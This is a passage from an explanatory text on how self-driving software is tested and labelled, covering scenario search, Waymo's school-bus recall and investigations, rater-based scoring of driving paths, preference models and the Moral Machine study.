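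The search program needs the scene described as a list of numbers. When another car cuts in ahead, these might be the gap it leaves, the difference in speed and how hard it brakes afterwards. The simulator runs a batch of variants and gives each a danger score, such as the shortest time to collision. The search program keeps the most dangerous variants, creates new ones with similar numbers, and repeats this until it has many near misses and crashes.

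Such a collection greatly exaggerates how dangerous traffic is, which is useful for training but misleading as a measure of safety. A method called importance sampling corrects for this by giving each variant a weight:

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs, and $d(x_i)$ is 1 if variant $x_i$ was dangerous and 0 otherwise. The probability of drawing that variant is $p(x_i)$ in normal traffic and $q(x_i)$ in the search program. If the program draws a variant a thousand times as often as it would come up in normal traffic, each draw is weighted by one thousandth.

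This can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If a dangerous event happens in one normal cut-in out of a million, a developer who draws cut-ins at random needs about 100 million runs to estimate its frequency with a standard error of 10%. If half of the program's variants are dangerous and all the dangerous ones have the same weight, about 100 runs are enough. In practice the weights vary a great deal, so the reduction is smaller. The estimate also depends on $p$, which the developer has to work out from recordings that contain the least information about the rarest variants.

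A search can vary only the numbers in its list. If none of them represents the stop sign on a school bus, the search will not produce a case in which the sign is extended, however long it runs.

Generative world models are meant to loosen this limit. Such a model is a neural network that developers train on recorded driving to continue a video. It takes the images so far and the car's next action, and generates the images that would plausibly follow. Repeating this step simulates a street that the driving software can drive through, without anyone having built it by hand. A developer might use a world model to add snow to a road that the fleet has recorded only in sunshine.

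However, such a network is trained to produce images that resemble its recordings, so it has little to learn from when recordings of a case are scarce. A network that has seen few stopped school buses may generate scenes where the stop sign folds away at the wrong moment, or where the children wait on the kerb when real children would not. A car trained in these scenes would learn the errors too. The developer therefore needs some real examples of a rare case to check the artificial ones, although far fewer than training on real examples alone would take.

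### Labels for things that nobody did

A simulator can show that a manoeuvre ends in a collision, but not which manoeuvre is right when several would avoid a collision, or when the fault lies in how the car got into the situation.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a girl who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV on her way to her elementary school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo also simulated the same situation with a fully attentive human driver, who, according to its model, would have hit her at about 14 mph.

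That comparison holds the approach speed fixed. A different simulation could vary it. At constant braking, a car's speed after a distance $d$ satisfies

$$v^2 = v_0^2 - 2ad$$

where $v_0$ is the speed at which it started to brake and $a$ is the deceleration. Going from 17 to 6 mph makes $2ad$ equal to 289 − 36 = 253. The square root of 253 is about 15.9, so a car that braked just as hard over the same distance from just under 16 mph would have stopped before it reached her. This is only a rough calculation from rounded figures, but it changes the question from how well the car reacted to how fast it should have been going. There were other children and a crossing guard in the area. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools, including whether they keep to the posted limits.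 Neither simulation can settle what speed is right there, since that depends on the law and on how much delay people will accept for the sake of children they can't see.

Huang and colleagues used descriptions instead of a simulator to make cases. For each recorded decision, they selected other actions the car could plausibly have chosen, and Gemini labelled each as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. Experts then reviewed the labels in two rounds, correcting errors and discarding cases that stayed ambiguous. Before any corrections, the experts agreed with 76.11% of these labels, compared with 84.69% of the model's annotations of what the car actually did. Judging an action that nobody took is evidently harder than describing one on video. Nobody tested the alternatives, so the labels are assessments of risk rather than observed outcomes.

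The correct answers depend on how the three labels are defined, so another team could have produced different answers from the same video. "Unsafe" includes actions that risk breaking a traffic rule or leaving the drivable area. Read literally, this makes it unsafe to edge past a red light to let an ambulance through, or to mount an empty kerb to avoid a collision. British respondents to the Law Commissions were almost evenly divided over mounting the kerb. "Suboptimal" covers both needlessly thin safety margins and needlessly slow progress, so a network that learns from the label alone can't tell a slightly risky action from a slightly slow one.

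### A rule that everybody knew

Repair starts from an actual failure, so the developer at least knows that the case matters. The best-documented recent example involves Waymo's cars and school buses, where nobody disputed how the cars should behave.

FOX 7 Austin's *TxDOT urges drivers to reduce speeds, eliminate distractions near campuses* explains that Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. They must wait until the bus moves off, the lights go out or the bus driver signals them to go. Only drivers on the far side of a divided road are exempt.

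Cameras on Austin Independent School District buses recorded Waymo's cars breaking this rule 19 times between 19 August 2025, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street and turned left around a stopped bus, close to children getting off. A news report about that incident prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in October, according to the agency's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

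Waymo explained in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which NHTSA published, why its cars had driven past school buses with flashing lights. The cars had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had not caused this problem before a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new software, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

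Most of the fleet received this release in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past its extended stop arm, which Waymo later identified as the first known event of this kind. Its engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all the affected cars so that staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on takes precedence over making way for other vehicles. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

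Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault. Austin's schools alone had counted 19 violations by then, so at least seven had another cause or one that Waymo had not established. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all, which is another reason to suspect more than one problem.

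### After the software change

The district soon concluded that the correction had failed. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), sent to Waymo on 20 November, its lawyers wrote that five of the 19 violations came after a letter of 5 November in which the company gave assurances about its updates. In one of them, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets while school buses were running. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient.

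Those five violations are weak evidence against the correction. The installation took until 17 November and the last of the 19 violations happened on 14 November, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software.

Later violations are harder to explain this way. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reported a 20th citation as of 1 December. Hafezizadeh then offered his buses for testing, and in early December Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot and spent four hours with seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo described its work with the district as "data collection of various light patterns and conditions", according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). Hafezizadeh said Waymo had "another two or three violations" after that.

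Four hours of testing in a parking lot can supply examples of lights and stop arms, but it can't show that a rare fault is gone. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars encountered school buses thousands of times a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Suppose one encounter in a thousand went wrong. That rate may be too high or too low, because not every encounter involves a stopped bus and not every bus has a camera. If the two test cars each passed a bus every two minutes, they made 240 passes in total, and the chance of the fault appearing at least once was about 21%.

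By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News, and by early March it had issued 25 tickets, as a district police officer told The Texas Tribune (2026). Other counts from January differ by one. Taken together, these figures give a rough rate:

| Period | New violations in Austin | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 | 1.5 |
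| 15 November 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Mid-January to early March 2026 | 1 | 0.1 |

The district counted six further violations by early March, compared with about 25 expected at the original rate. School holidays explain part of the drop. But even if the cars had met only half as many buses as before, the chance of six or fewer violations would have been about 3%. Something probably improved, but the figures don't show how much of the drop came from the November correction, later changes or a shift in where the cars drove.

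On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which is an inquiry into whether a recall has solved the problem. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when every affected car had the correction. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

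NHTSA says most of the Waymo school bus incidents it counted came after the software fix. It must have included incidents from outside Austin or incidents that weren't ticketed, because 19 of Austin's 25 tickets date from before the fix. The agency has not published its total. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA marked the number as confidential and listed only eight citations from Austin.

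The rate of incidents could have fallen even if most of them happened after the correction. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week in autumn 2025 and later more than four million, and the investigation stayed open for nearly a year after the correction. If the cars met four times as many stopped buses after the correction as before, there could be more incidents after it than before even if the risk at each bus had halved. The answer depends on how often the cars encountered a stopped school bus in each period. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of these encounters for each vehicle, but Waymo has publicly said only that there are "thousands" a week.

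### Was a case missing?

Reed and colleagues would expect trouble where good cases are scarce, but stopped school buses are a poor example of scarcity. NHTSA noted in October 2025 that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles that July, and Peña's figure suggests that its cars had met many buses. The cars had also stopped for the buses in the incidents that the recall describes, so the system was already applying some form of the rule.

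Engineers divide what an automated vehicle does into perception (establishing what is there), prediction (estimating what others will do next) and planning (choosing an action). In a vehicle trained end to end, one network may do all three, but the division still helps to locate errors. On Waymo's account, the fault behind the recall began in prediction, where the software misjudged whether the car was in the way, and took effect in planning, where it ranked moving out of the way above staying put. The recall report does not mention a shortage of training cases or specify whether the system learned the ranking or engineers wrote it.

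A more specific case may still have been missing. The feature for priority vehicles had been in the cars before August without causing this behaviour, and a change elsewhere in the software triggered it. Tests that the old version had passed were no longer evidence about the new one. A developer therefore has to rerun the whole collection of cases with every release, and the collection has to include scenes in which the car waits beside a school bus for a long time with other traffic around it. There is no record of whether Waymo ran such tests before the August release.

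On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped in the street opposite a school bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car's software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates accidents and makes recommendations, used video to reconstruct the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

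The car had behaved correctly until a person gave the wrong answer to its question about the bus. The software may have needed to ask about a bus in clear daylight because of a perception problem, but the preliminary findings don't explain it, and the board has not yet determined a probable cause. The causes of the other violations after November 2025 are also undetermined, and NHTSA lists finding them among the purposes of its new query.

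A hybrid system with a written rule never to move while the stop arm is out could have blocked the manoeuvres described in the recall, provided that the car perceived the stop arm correctly. The rule might not have helped on 12 January, because it depends on the same fact that the assistant got wrong.

A repair that makes a car more reluctant to move can also make it more likely to block emergency vehicles. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. According to The Texas Tribune, a police officer moved the car within two minutes, and local officials said it had not significantly hindered the response. Nothing on record connects this incident with the school bus correction, but engineers who make such a repair have to check it against ambulance cases as well as bus cases.

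The scene of 12 January would also have made poor training material in its raw form, because a network that learned from the human drivers would have learned to keep going. The driverless Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop that morning. Five human drivers passed the same bus, four while the Waymo car stood still and one just behind the car when it set off. Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by people.

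## Deciding which behaviour in a case is correct

Austin's video of human drivers passing a stopped school bus has no label marking their behaviour as wrong. Developers can base a label for such a case on the driver's own action, on the judgement of people who review the case afterwards, or on a formula that scores possible paths.

### What recorded drivers teach

If each case is labelled with what the driver did, the network learns drivers' habits. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) measured two such habits, following distance and speed, in more than 100,000 short recordings that Waymo published from six American cities.

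The score for following distance is based on the American advice to stay three seconds behind the vehicle ahead. It is the actual gap divided by the distance the car covers in three seconds, up to a maximum of 1. At 60 mph that distance is about 80 metres, so a driver who leaves 40 metres scores 0.5. Just over half of the drivers kept the full distance, and almost 80% scored at least 0.75. The score for speed is the limit divided by the car's speed. Drivers kept to the limit a little over 60% of the time, and few scored below 0.75, which means driving a third over the limit.

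The three-second gap is advice, not law, and a driver who has just been cut off gets a low score despite having done nothing wrong. For speed, Bogdoll and colleagues left out cars moving at less than 80% of the limit, because many of those were parked or stuck in traffic. The 60% therefore applies only to cars moving at 80% of the limit or faster.

A network that copies human drivers can do worse than most of them. Suppose that 60% of drivers on a road travel at the limit of 30 mph and 40% travel at 35 mph. A network trained to minimise the squared difference between its speed and the recorded speeds learns to drive at their average, 32 mph, so it always speeds even though most of the drivers did not. A network that reproduces the recorded mix of speeds would speed 40% of the time.

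Bogdoll and colleagues argue that people bend rules slightly to keep traffic flowing, that others accept this, and that a vehicle which ignores this practice can disturb traffic. They therefore don't regard the deviations as a defect in the data. The same figures can be evidence of widespread bad driving or of an informal norm, and the recordings can't show which interpretation is correct.

In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in the United States because their driver-assistance software could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph when it detected nobody else nearby. Many people drive like this, but the law requires a full stop, so human-like behaviour can still be unlawful. Tesla removed the rolling stop with a software update. Its engineers had built it in as a feature, so this is not evidence that a network learned it from recordings.

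### Choosing whose driving to copy

Hagendorff (2020), in *Ethical behavior in humans and machines*, proposed selecting training data by the quality of the behaviour it comes from. He rejects the assumption that more data always gives a better system, and wants developers to learn from the people who are most competent at the task. For self-driving cars, he lists traits that predict crashes, such as youth, aggressiveness, impulsivity and inexperience. He adds signs that sensors could pick up during the drive, including tailgating, pedal pressure and verbal outbursts. Developers would then exclude the data of risky drivers or give it less weight:

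$$\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_{i} w_i\,\ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\,a_i\big)$$

This is the earlier training formula with a weight $w_i$ for each case. A weight of 0 removes the case, and a weight between 0 and 1 reduces its influence.

The list mixes conduct with characteristics that predict it. Tailgating is itself bad driving, but age and sex only indicate how a group drives on average, so a filter based on them would discard a careful young man's recordings and keep those of a middle-aged woman who rolls through stop signs. Hagendorff's predictors also include low income and poor mental health, which a manufacturer would have to infer about its customers. He acknowledges that this kind of tracking is morally contested. Filtering only by how people drive avoids most of the problem.

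Even that filter reduces coverage. If keeping the three-second distance and obeying the speed limit were independent, requiring both would leave only about 30% of the drivers in Waymo's recordings. It would also discard many of the dangerous drives, since careful drivers seldom get into trouble and so provide few examples of how to get out of it. A filter that removes every rule violation also removes examples of drivers edging past a red light to let an ambulance through.

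### Paths that a formula prefers

Unlike a filter, which can only select from what drivers did, a formula can also score paths that nobody took. NAVSIM, a widely used test for driving software, gives each path up to 100 points. It heavily penalises collisions and leaving the road, and also scores comfort and progress along the route.

By this measure, the recorded drive is often not the best example to learn from. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) rated 317 million possible paths and, in 61.3% of the scenes, found one that scored higher than the recorded drive. The recorded drives averaged 94.9 points. Among the 45,413 that scored below 95, all but 160 lost points on only one of the weighted criteria, progress, which means they were marked down for being slow.

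A system trained by reinforcement learning can correct the supposed fault of driving too slowly. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a planner that scored 95.8 points, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. The planner closely matched them on avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but scored higher on progress, with 91.5 against their 87.5. Whether this is better driving depends on why the people were slower. A driver may hold back because a child could step out from behind a parked van, and a formula with no term for hidden pedestrians gives that caution a lower score.

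### Waymo's rated paths

Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset relies on human judgement instead. In *WOD-E2E* (October 2025), Xu, Lin and colleagues explain how they selected 4,021 recordings of rare situations and had experts rate possible paths in them. Waymo has published the ratings for 479 recordings and keeps those for another 1,505 hidden to test other developers' systems.

Labellers first look for the earliest moment when the critical event is visible. A prediction model then generates up to 64 paths that the car could take over the next five seconds. Software groups these by driving decision, such as braking or changing lanes, and selects a varied set, usually fewer than 12. Trained raters choose three paths from this set. At least one should be the best or an appropriate action, and the others should show different and possibly worse behaviour.

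Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a safety, legality or reaction-time violation, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They may deduct more when several faults occur together. At least one of the three paths must score above 6, although the lowest top score in the published distribution is exactly 6.

These deductions contain a moral judgement. Before any discretionary deductions, a path with a near miss scores 8, and so does a path that brakes needlessly and then hesitates. Breaking the law loses as many points as creating a danger. In Amey's example of a car that must briefly speed to get past two lorries, the illegal path and the unsafe path could each lose 2 points, so the scores would not resolve the conflict.

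The raters also have information that a driver lacks, because they can play the recording forward and see what the other road users did next. This helps them spot collisions, but it can also make a risky path look harmless. For example, a car that drives fast and close past a parked van gets through safely in the recording if nobody happened to step out.

### How Waymo computes the score

Driving software will rarely plan exactly one of the three rated paths, so Waymo needs a way to score everything in between. It does this with the rater feedback score. Around each rated path, it draws a rectangle at three seconds and another at five seconds. A planned path that is inside the rectangle gets the full rating $s$, and outside it the score falls off quickly:

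$$s\times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\;0)},\qquad m=\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\;\frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ is how far the plan is ahead of or behind the rated path, and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ is how far it is to the side. The tolerances $\tau$ are 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways at three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. They apply in full at 11 metres per second (about 25 mph) and above, and shrink to half at walking pace. At each of the two times, Waymo takes the highest value from the three rated paths. It then averages the two results and raises anything below 4 to 4.

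Suppose a car travelling at 25 mph plans a path close to one rated 10. After three seconds the plan is half a metre to the side of the rated path and 3 metres behind, which is inside the rectangle, so it scores 10. After five seconds it is 2.7 metres to the side, or 1.5 times the tolerance, and the score drops to $10\times 0.1^{0.5}$, about 3.2. If a second path rated 6 passes close to the same spot, the plan scores 6 at five seconds instead of 3.2. Its final score is then the average of 10 and 6, which is 8.

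According to *NTR* (2026), a plan takes its score from the closest rated path, whereas Waymo's formula uses the rated path that gives the highest score. The two rules can give different scores where the tolerance rectangles overlap. For example, a plan that lies within the tolerance of a path rated 10 but is slightly nearer to one rated 6 scores 10 under Waymo's formula and 6 under the rule *NTR* describes.

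### Where the best systems stand

In Waymo's 2025 contest on this dataset, the system Poutine finished first with 7.99 on the hidden ratings. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reported 8.135, the best published result by October 2026. It used Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, and added a controller that adjusts how strongly this text influences the plan. The previous best was 8.079, from *DriveMA* (2026). *SWIFT* (2026), a newer system from November, reached 8.005. The improvement since the contest, about 0.15 points, is equivalent to one fewer two-point deduction in roughly every 13 scenes.

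*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the recorded drive scores only 8.13 on the published ratings, compared with 8.12 for an early version of the paper's own system. The recordings come from a mixture of human drivers and Waymo's software, so this is not a purely human benchmark. The recorded drive may have lost points because the raters found fault with the driving, or because none of the three rated paths resembled what the car did, in which case even excellent driving would score poorly.

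Developers can use the ratings for training as well as testing. Rowe and colleagues used the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, and with fewer than 500 rated cases they raised Poutine's result on the hidden ratings from 7.91 to 7.99. *VL-DPO* (2026) reports that a simpler method, imitating the highest-rated path in each case, raised a motion model's average rater score from 7.08 to 7.86. A few hundred rated cases can therefore noticeably change a network that has already learned to drive from other data.

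Learning from raters can also lead a network away from the recorded drive. *FROST-Drive* (2026) trained directly on the rater score, even though this increased the distance from the recording. The table shows the overall score, this distance, and the score on scenes that Waymo had picked by hand as especially hard. The figures are from *DriveMA*, which lists them for earlier systems.

| System | Rater score | Average distance from recorded path over 5 seconds | Rater score on hand-picked hard scenes |
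|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 8.04 | 2.65 m | 7.20 |
| Poutine | 7.99 | 2.74 m | 6.89 |
| FROST-Drive | 7.86 | 3.57 m | 7.09 |
| DiffusionLTF | 7.72 | 2.89 m | 6.41 |
| AutoVLA | 7.56 | 2.96 m | 6.94 |

FROST-Drive's driving differs much more from the recordings than Poutine's, but it does better on the hard scenes. AutoVLA also does slightly better than Poutine on those scenes, although it does much worse overall.

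### What an average of 8 can hide

The overall score averages eleven categories of scene, so it can mask weak results in one of them. The smaller version of DriveMA scored 8.06 overall but only 7.25 on the hand-picked hard scenes.

The minimum score of 4 also hides how serious a failure is. A plan that drives into a wall gets 4 points, the same as one that strays just far enough from a good path to get the minimum. If a system scored a perfect 10 in two-thirds of all scenes and failed completely in the rest, scoring 4, its average would be 8. A system that made one two-point mistake in every scene would have the same average, but most people would much prefer to ride in the second one.

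Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, checked what high scores mean in 151 of the rated scenes by asking whether a planned path added any unsafe behaviour compared with the recorded drive. Their version of Poutine added unsafe behaviour in 65% of the scenes, and RAP in 51%. Even among the plans with the highest rater scores, 40% added unsafe behaviour.

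In one scene, the plan scored a perfect 10 even though it didn't yield to a cyclist and the recorded car did. The path that Waymo's raters had given full marks didn't yield either, so the two groups of judges disagreed about the right behaviour. In another scene, the best-rated path turned left properly, but the plan headed for the edge of the road and still got 10, because the rectangles were too loose for a sharp curve. Better geometry would fix that error, but it wouldn't resolve the disagreement about the cyclist.

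Sun and colleagues told annotators to flag unnecessary manoeuvres and possible future risks too, so the 65% is not the share of Poutine's plans that were dangerous. A third of the plans had faults in the driving-quality category and 17% in the collision category. The method treats the recorded drive as the standard, so it can't detect a mistake that the recorded driver also made. Sun and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, because they are proposing their own test as a replacement.

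Three of its five annotators were researchers on the project, and they reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The two outsiders were less consistent. Two of the researchers had also been inconsistent at first, until the group added more examples to the instructions. Training raters this way makes their labels more reliable, but it may do so by teaching them the instructor's view.

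Annotators could also answer "not sure", and Sun and colleagues excluded those cases. When they also removed the scenes on which the three researchers disagreed, the accuracy of models trained to predict the researchers' verdicts rose from 72% to 92.9% for a small model and from 72% to 100% for a larger one. They conclude that most of the remaining errors came from ambiguous labels. The test set was probably tiny, since 13 correct answers out of 14 would give 92.9%. A vehicle also still has to act in scenes on which raters disagree.

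### From choices to scores

People often find it easier to say which of two behaviours is better than to give each one a number. A preference model turns such choices into scores. The usual version, which goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952, gives each behaviour a score $R$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is ahead by 1 point, and 88% if A is ahead by 2 points.

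For example, a car that comes up behind a cyclist can wait (A), squeeze past (B), or cross the centre line and overtake with plenty of room (C). If 75% of raters prefer waiting to squeezing past, then $R(A)-R(B)=\ln(0.75/0.25)$, or about 1.10. If 60% prefer the wide pass to waiting, $R(C)-R(A)$ is about 0.41. Adding the two differences puts C about 1.50 points ahead of B, so the model predicts that about 82% of raters would prefer C to B, even though nobody has compared them.

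To score cases that no rater has seen, developers train a neural network on people's choices. The network calculates $R$ from a description of the situation and the action.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every behaviour's score changes nothing. The scores therefore rank the behaviours but don't show whether even the best one is acceptable. Waymo's deductions are an attempt to measure whether a behaviour is acceptable.

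The model also produces the same fitted scores whether raters are unsure about a close call or hold opposing views. If 75% of their choices are for A, every rater may lean towards A without being sure, or three-quarters of them may always choose A and the rest always choose B.

### Two raters and 200 unavoidable crashes

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses a preference model for the kind of case that interested Goodall. Its network takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and either keeps the car on course or swerves it left or right. The group wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers that includes how many pedestrians the car would hit in each direction.

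Two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied the relevant ethical theories, chose the more ethically appropriate action from each pair they compared. A preference model fitted to their choices supplied 70% of the reward in reinforcement learning, and fixed safety terms supplied the other 30%. In 42.5% of the test scenarios, the network's decisions agreed with a standard that always minimises casualties. Without the raters' preferences in training, agreement peaked at 90.3%.

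Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the network learned human ethics as people practise it. They say the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and showed omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than harm caused by not acting. But they also report that the learned reward levelled off while outcomes kept getting worse by the casualty standard. They take this as confirmation that the preference model had overfitted to noise in the raters' choices, meaning it had learned accidental features of the training data that don't hold elsewhere.

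Adding raters would help distinguish these two explanations, because it would average out noisy choices but not a bias that most people share. With only two raters, the result could also reflect personal quirks, which the paper lists as a limitation. Asking the same two people to judge the same pairs again would show how consistent they are, and a few dozen more raters would show whether their choices are typical.

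The pattern of errors also fits the moral explanation poorly. Swerving left was the correct answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios, and the network trained on preferences never chose it. If left was also correct in half of the test scenarios, the network got about 17 of the other 20 right. Omission bias should count against a swerve in either direction, but this network did swerve right. The raters may have had some reason to dislike left swerves in particular, or the network may have failed to learn one of the three actions.

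The two percentages are hard to compare. The 42.5% result is 17 correct out of 40 scenarios, so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 58%. No whole number of correct answers out of 40 or 200 gives 90.3%, so the group probably measured that peak differently. The task without raters was also easy, because the network could solve it by finding the smallest of three pedestrian counts in its input.

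A decision can match the casualty standard and still be wrong. Someone who believes that a driver may not redirect danger towards bystanders would count many of the network's "errors" as correct. The standard looks settled because the group revised its rules and scenarios until the people applying them agreed, and kept no record of how much they had disagreed before.

### Forty million forced choices

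Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine website in 2016, and it collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw 13 scenarios in which a self-driving car was about to kill one of two groups, and chose which group to spare. The groups differed in features such as number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and in whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

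Overall, people spared humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied between countries. The 130 countries studied formed three clusters, and the preference for the young was weaker in the cluster that included many East Asian and Islamic countries. A preference model fitted to all the answers would produce a single strength for the preference for the young, which would describe none of the clusters well.

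A common objection is that the website created some of the preferences it measured, because visitors had to choose and could not answer that the car should ignore a person's age or status. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray made this objection in *Nature* in 2020. When they offered equal treatment as an answer, most people chose it.

The reply is that a forced choice can still reveal indifference. People who think age doesn't matter should choose the young about half the time, so their choices would cancel out over millions of answers and any remaining preference would be real. A car in an unavoidable crash also has to end up somewhere, so not choosing isn't an option.

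This works only if people without a preference choose at random. Suppose that 80% of visitors want equal treatment, but when forced to decide they use age as a tie-breaker and spare the younger person 60% of the time. The other 20% always spare the younger person. Overall, the younger person is spared in 68% of cases. The result would also be 68% if everybody had a moderate preference for the young, and the preference model would assign youth the same score in both cases. Forty million answers make the 68% very precise but don't show which explanation is true.

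The second part of the reply is strongest for the number of victims, because every path has some expected number. It is weaker for age and status, because developers can build a car that doesn't use these features, which is what equal treatment would mean in practice.

Waymo's ratings have a milder form of the same problem. At least one of the three paths has to score above 6, so raters who think all three are bad have no good way to express this. Sun and colleagues avoided this kind of pressure by offering a "not sure" option.

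### Averaging, keeping or settling disagreement

When several people rate the same case differently, averaging their ratings works well if the differences come from mistakes. Errors such as misjudging a distance or overlooking a cone tend to cancel out, and four times as many raters roughly halve the error that remains. If the raters disagree about values, adding more raters only gives a more precise measure of the split. For example, averaging the British responses on mounting the kerb to avoid a collision would give a label of 52% correct, but the car has to either mount the kerb or stay off it.

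An average can also hide strong objections. Suppose that seven of ten raters give a path 10 points and the other three give it 2 because they consider it reckless. Its average is 7.6. All ten give a second path 7. The first path has the higher average, but a developer who wants to avoid anything that a sizeable minority considers reckless would choose the second.

Developers can make that choice only if they keep the individual ratings. The annotators in Sun and colleagues' study took about five to seven seconds per scene, so collecting ten opinions would take about a minute. Such quick judgements fall short of the considered ones Goodall had in mind, but developers could use them to find the cases that need longer thought. A network could also learn to predict how divided people would be about a new situation, and the vehicle could then slow down early to avoid a contested choice.

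Keeping the disagreement doesn't resolve it, however. The car still has to do one thing or the other at the kerb, and if nobody else has decided which, the developer decides by default through its software. Goodall's worry that manufacturers will favour their own passengers applies here, because a company could choose the raters or the averaging method that suits its customers. This is a good reason for a public authority to settle questions on which people's values differ. Texas has done so for school buses, so the correct label in those cases doesn't depend on what drivers say in a survey.

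An authority can't label thousands of cases one by one. It is better placed to decide general matters, such as the weights in an ethical goal function or rules extracted from many judgements. It can also be wrong or out of date, and it may change its mind. When it does, a developer who has kept the individual ratings and the raters' reasons, rather than only averages, can find and relabel the affected cases without asking the raters again.

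## Extracting explicit principles from judged cases

An authority that wants general rules for automated vehicles can look for them in cases that people have already judged. Even if Reed and colleagues are right that a vehicle will not derive such principles itself, people may be able to derive them for it. Researchers have tried this with programs that search for logical rules, with ranked lists of rules, with interviews and, more recently, with language models.

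### Six cases and a program

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a program that works out a principle in dialogue with an ethicist. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) demonstrates the program on a car that can take over from its human driver. The ethicist judges whether the car should take control when the driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something.

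The ethicist uses whole numbers to score how far each action satisfies or violates five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. For example, a driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores +1 for staying in lane and −1 for autonomy, and leaving the driver in charge reverses those scores. Both actions score the same on the other duties. The ethicist judges that the car should take control, so the program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's, which gives +2 for staying in lane and −2 for autonomy.

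The table gives these differences for all six cases. The last column names the part of the final rule that fits each case.

| Situation | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm | Fitting clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane | Leave driver in charge | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | General |
| Driver drifts in and out of the lane | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | Lane |
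| Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave driver in charge | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 | Harm |
| Hay bale ahead, another vehicle close behind, driver starts to brake | Take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 | Collision, harm |
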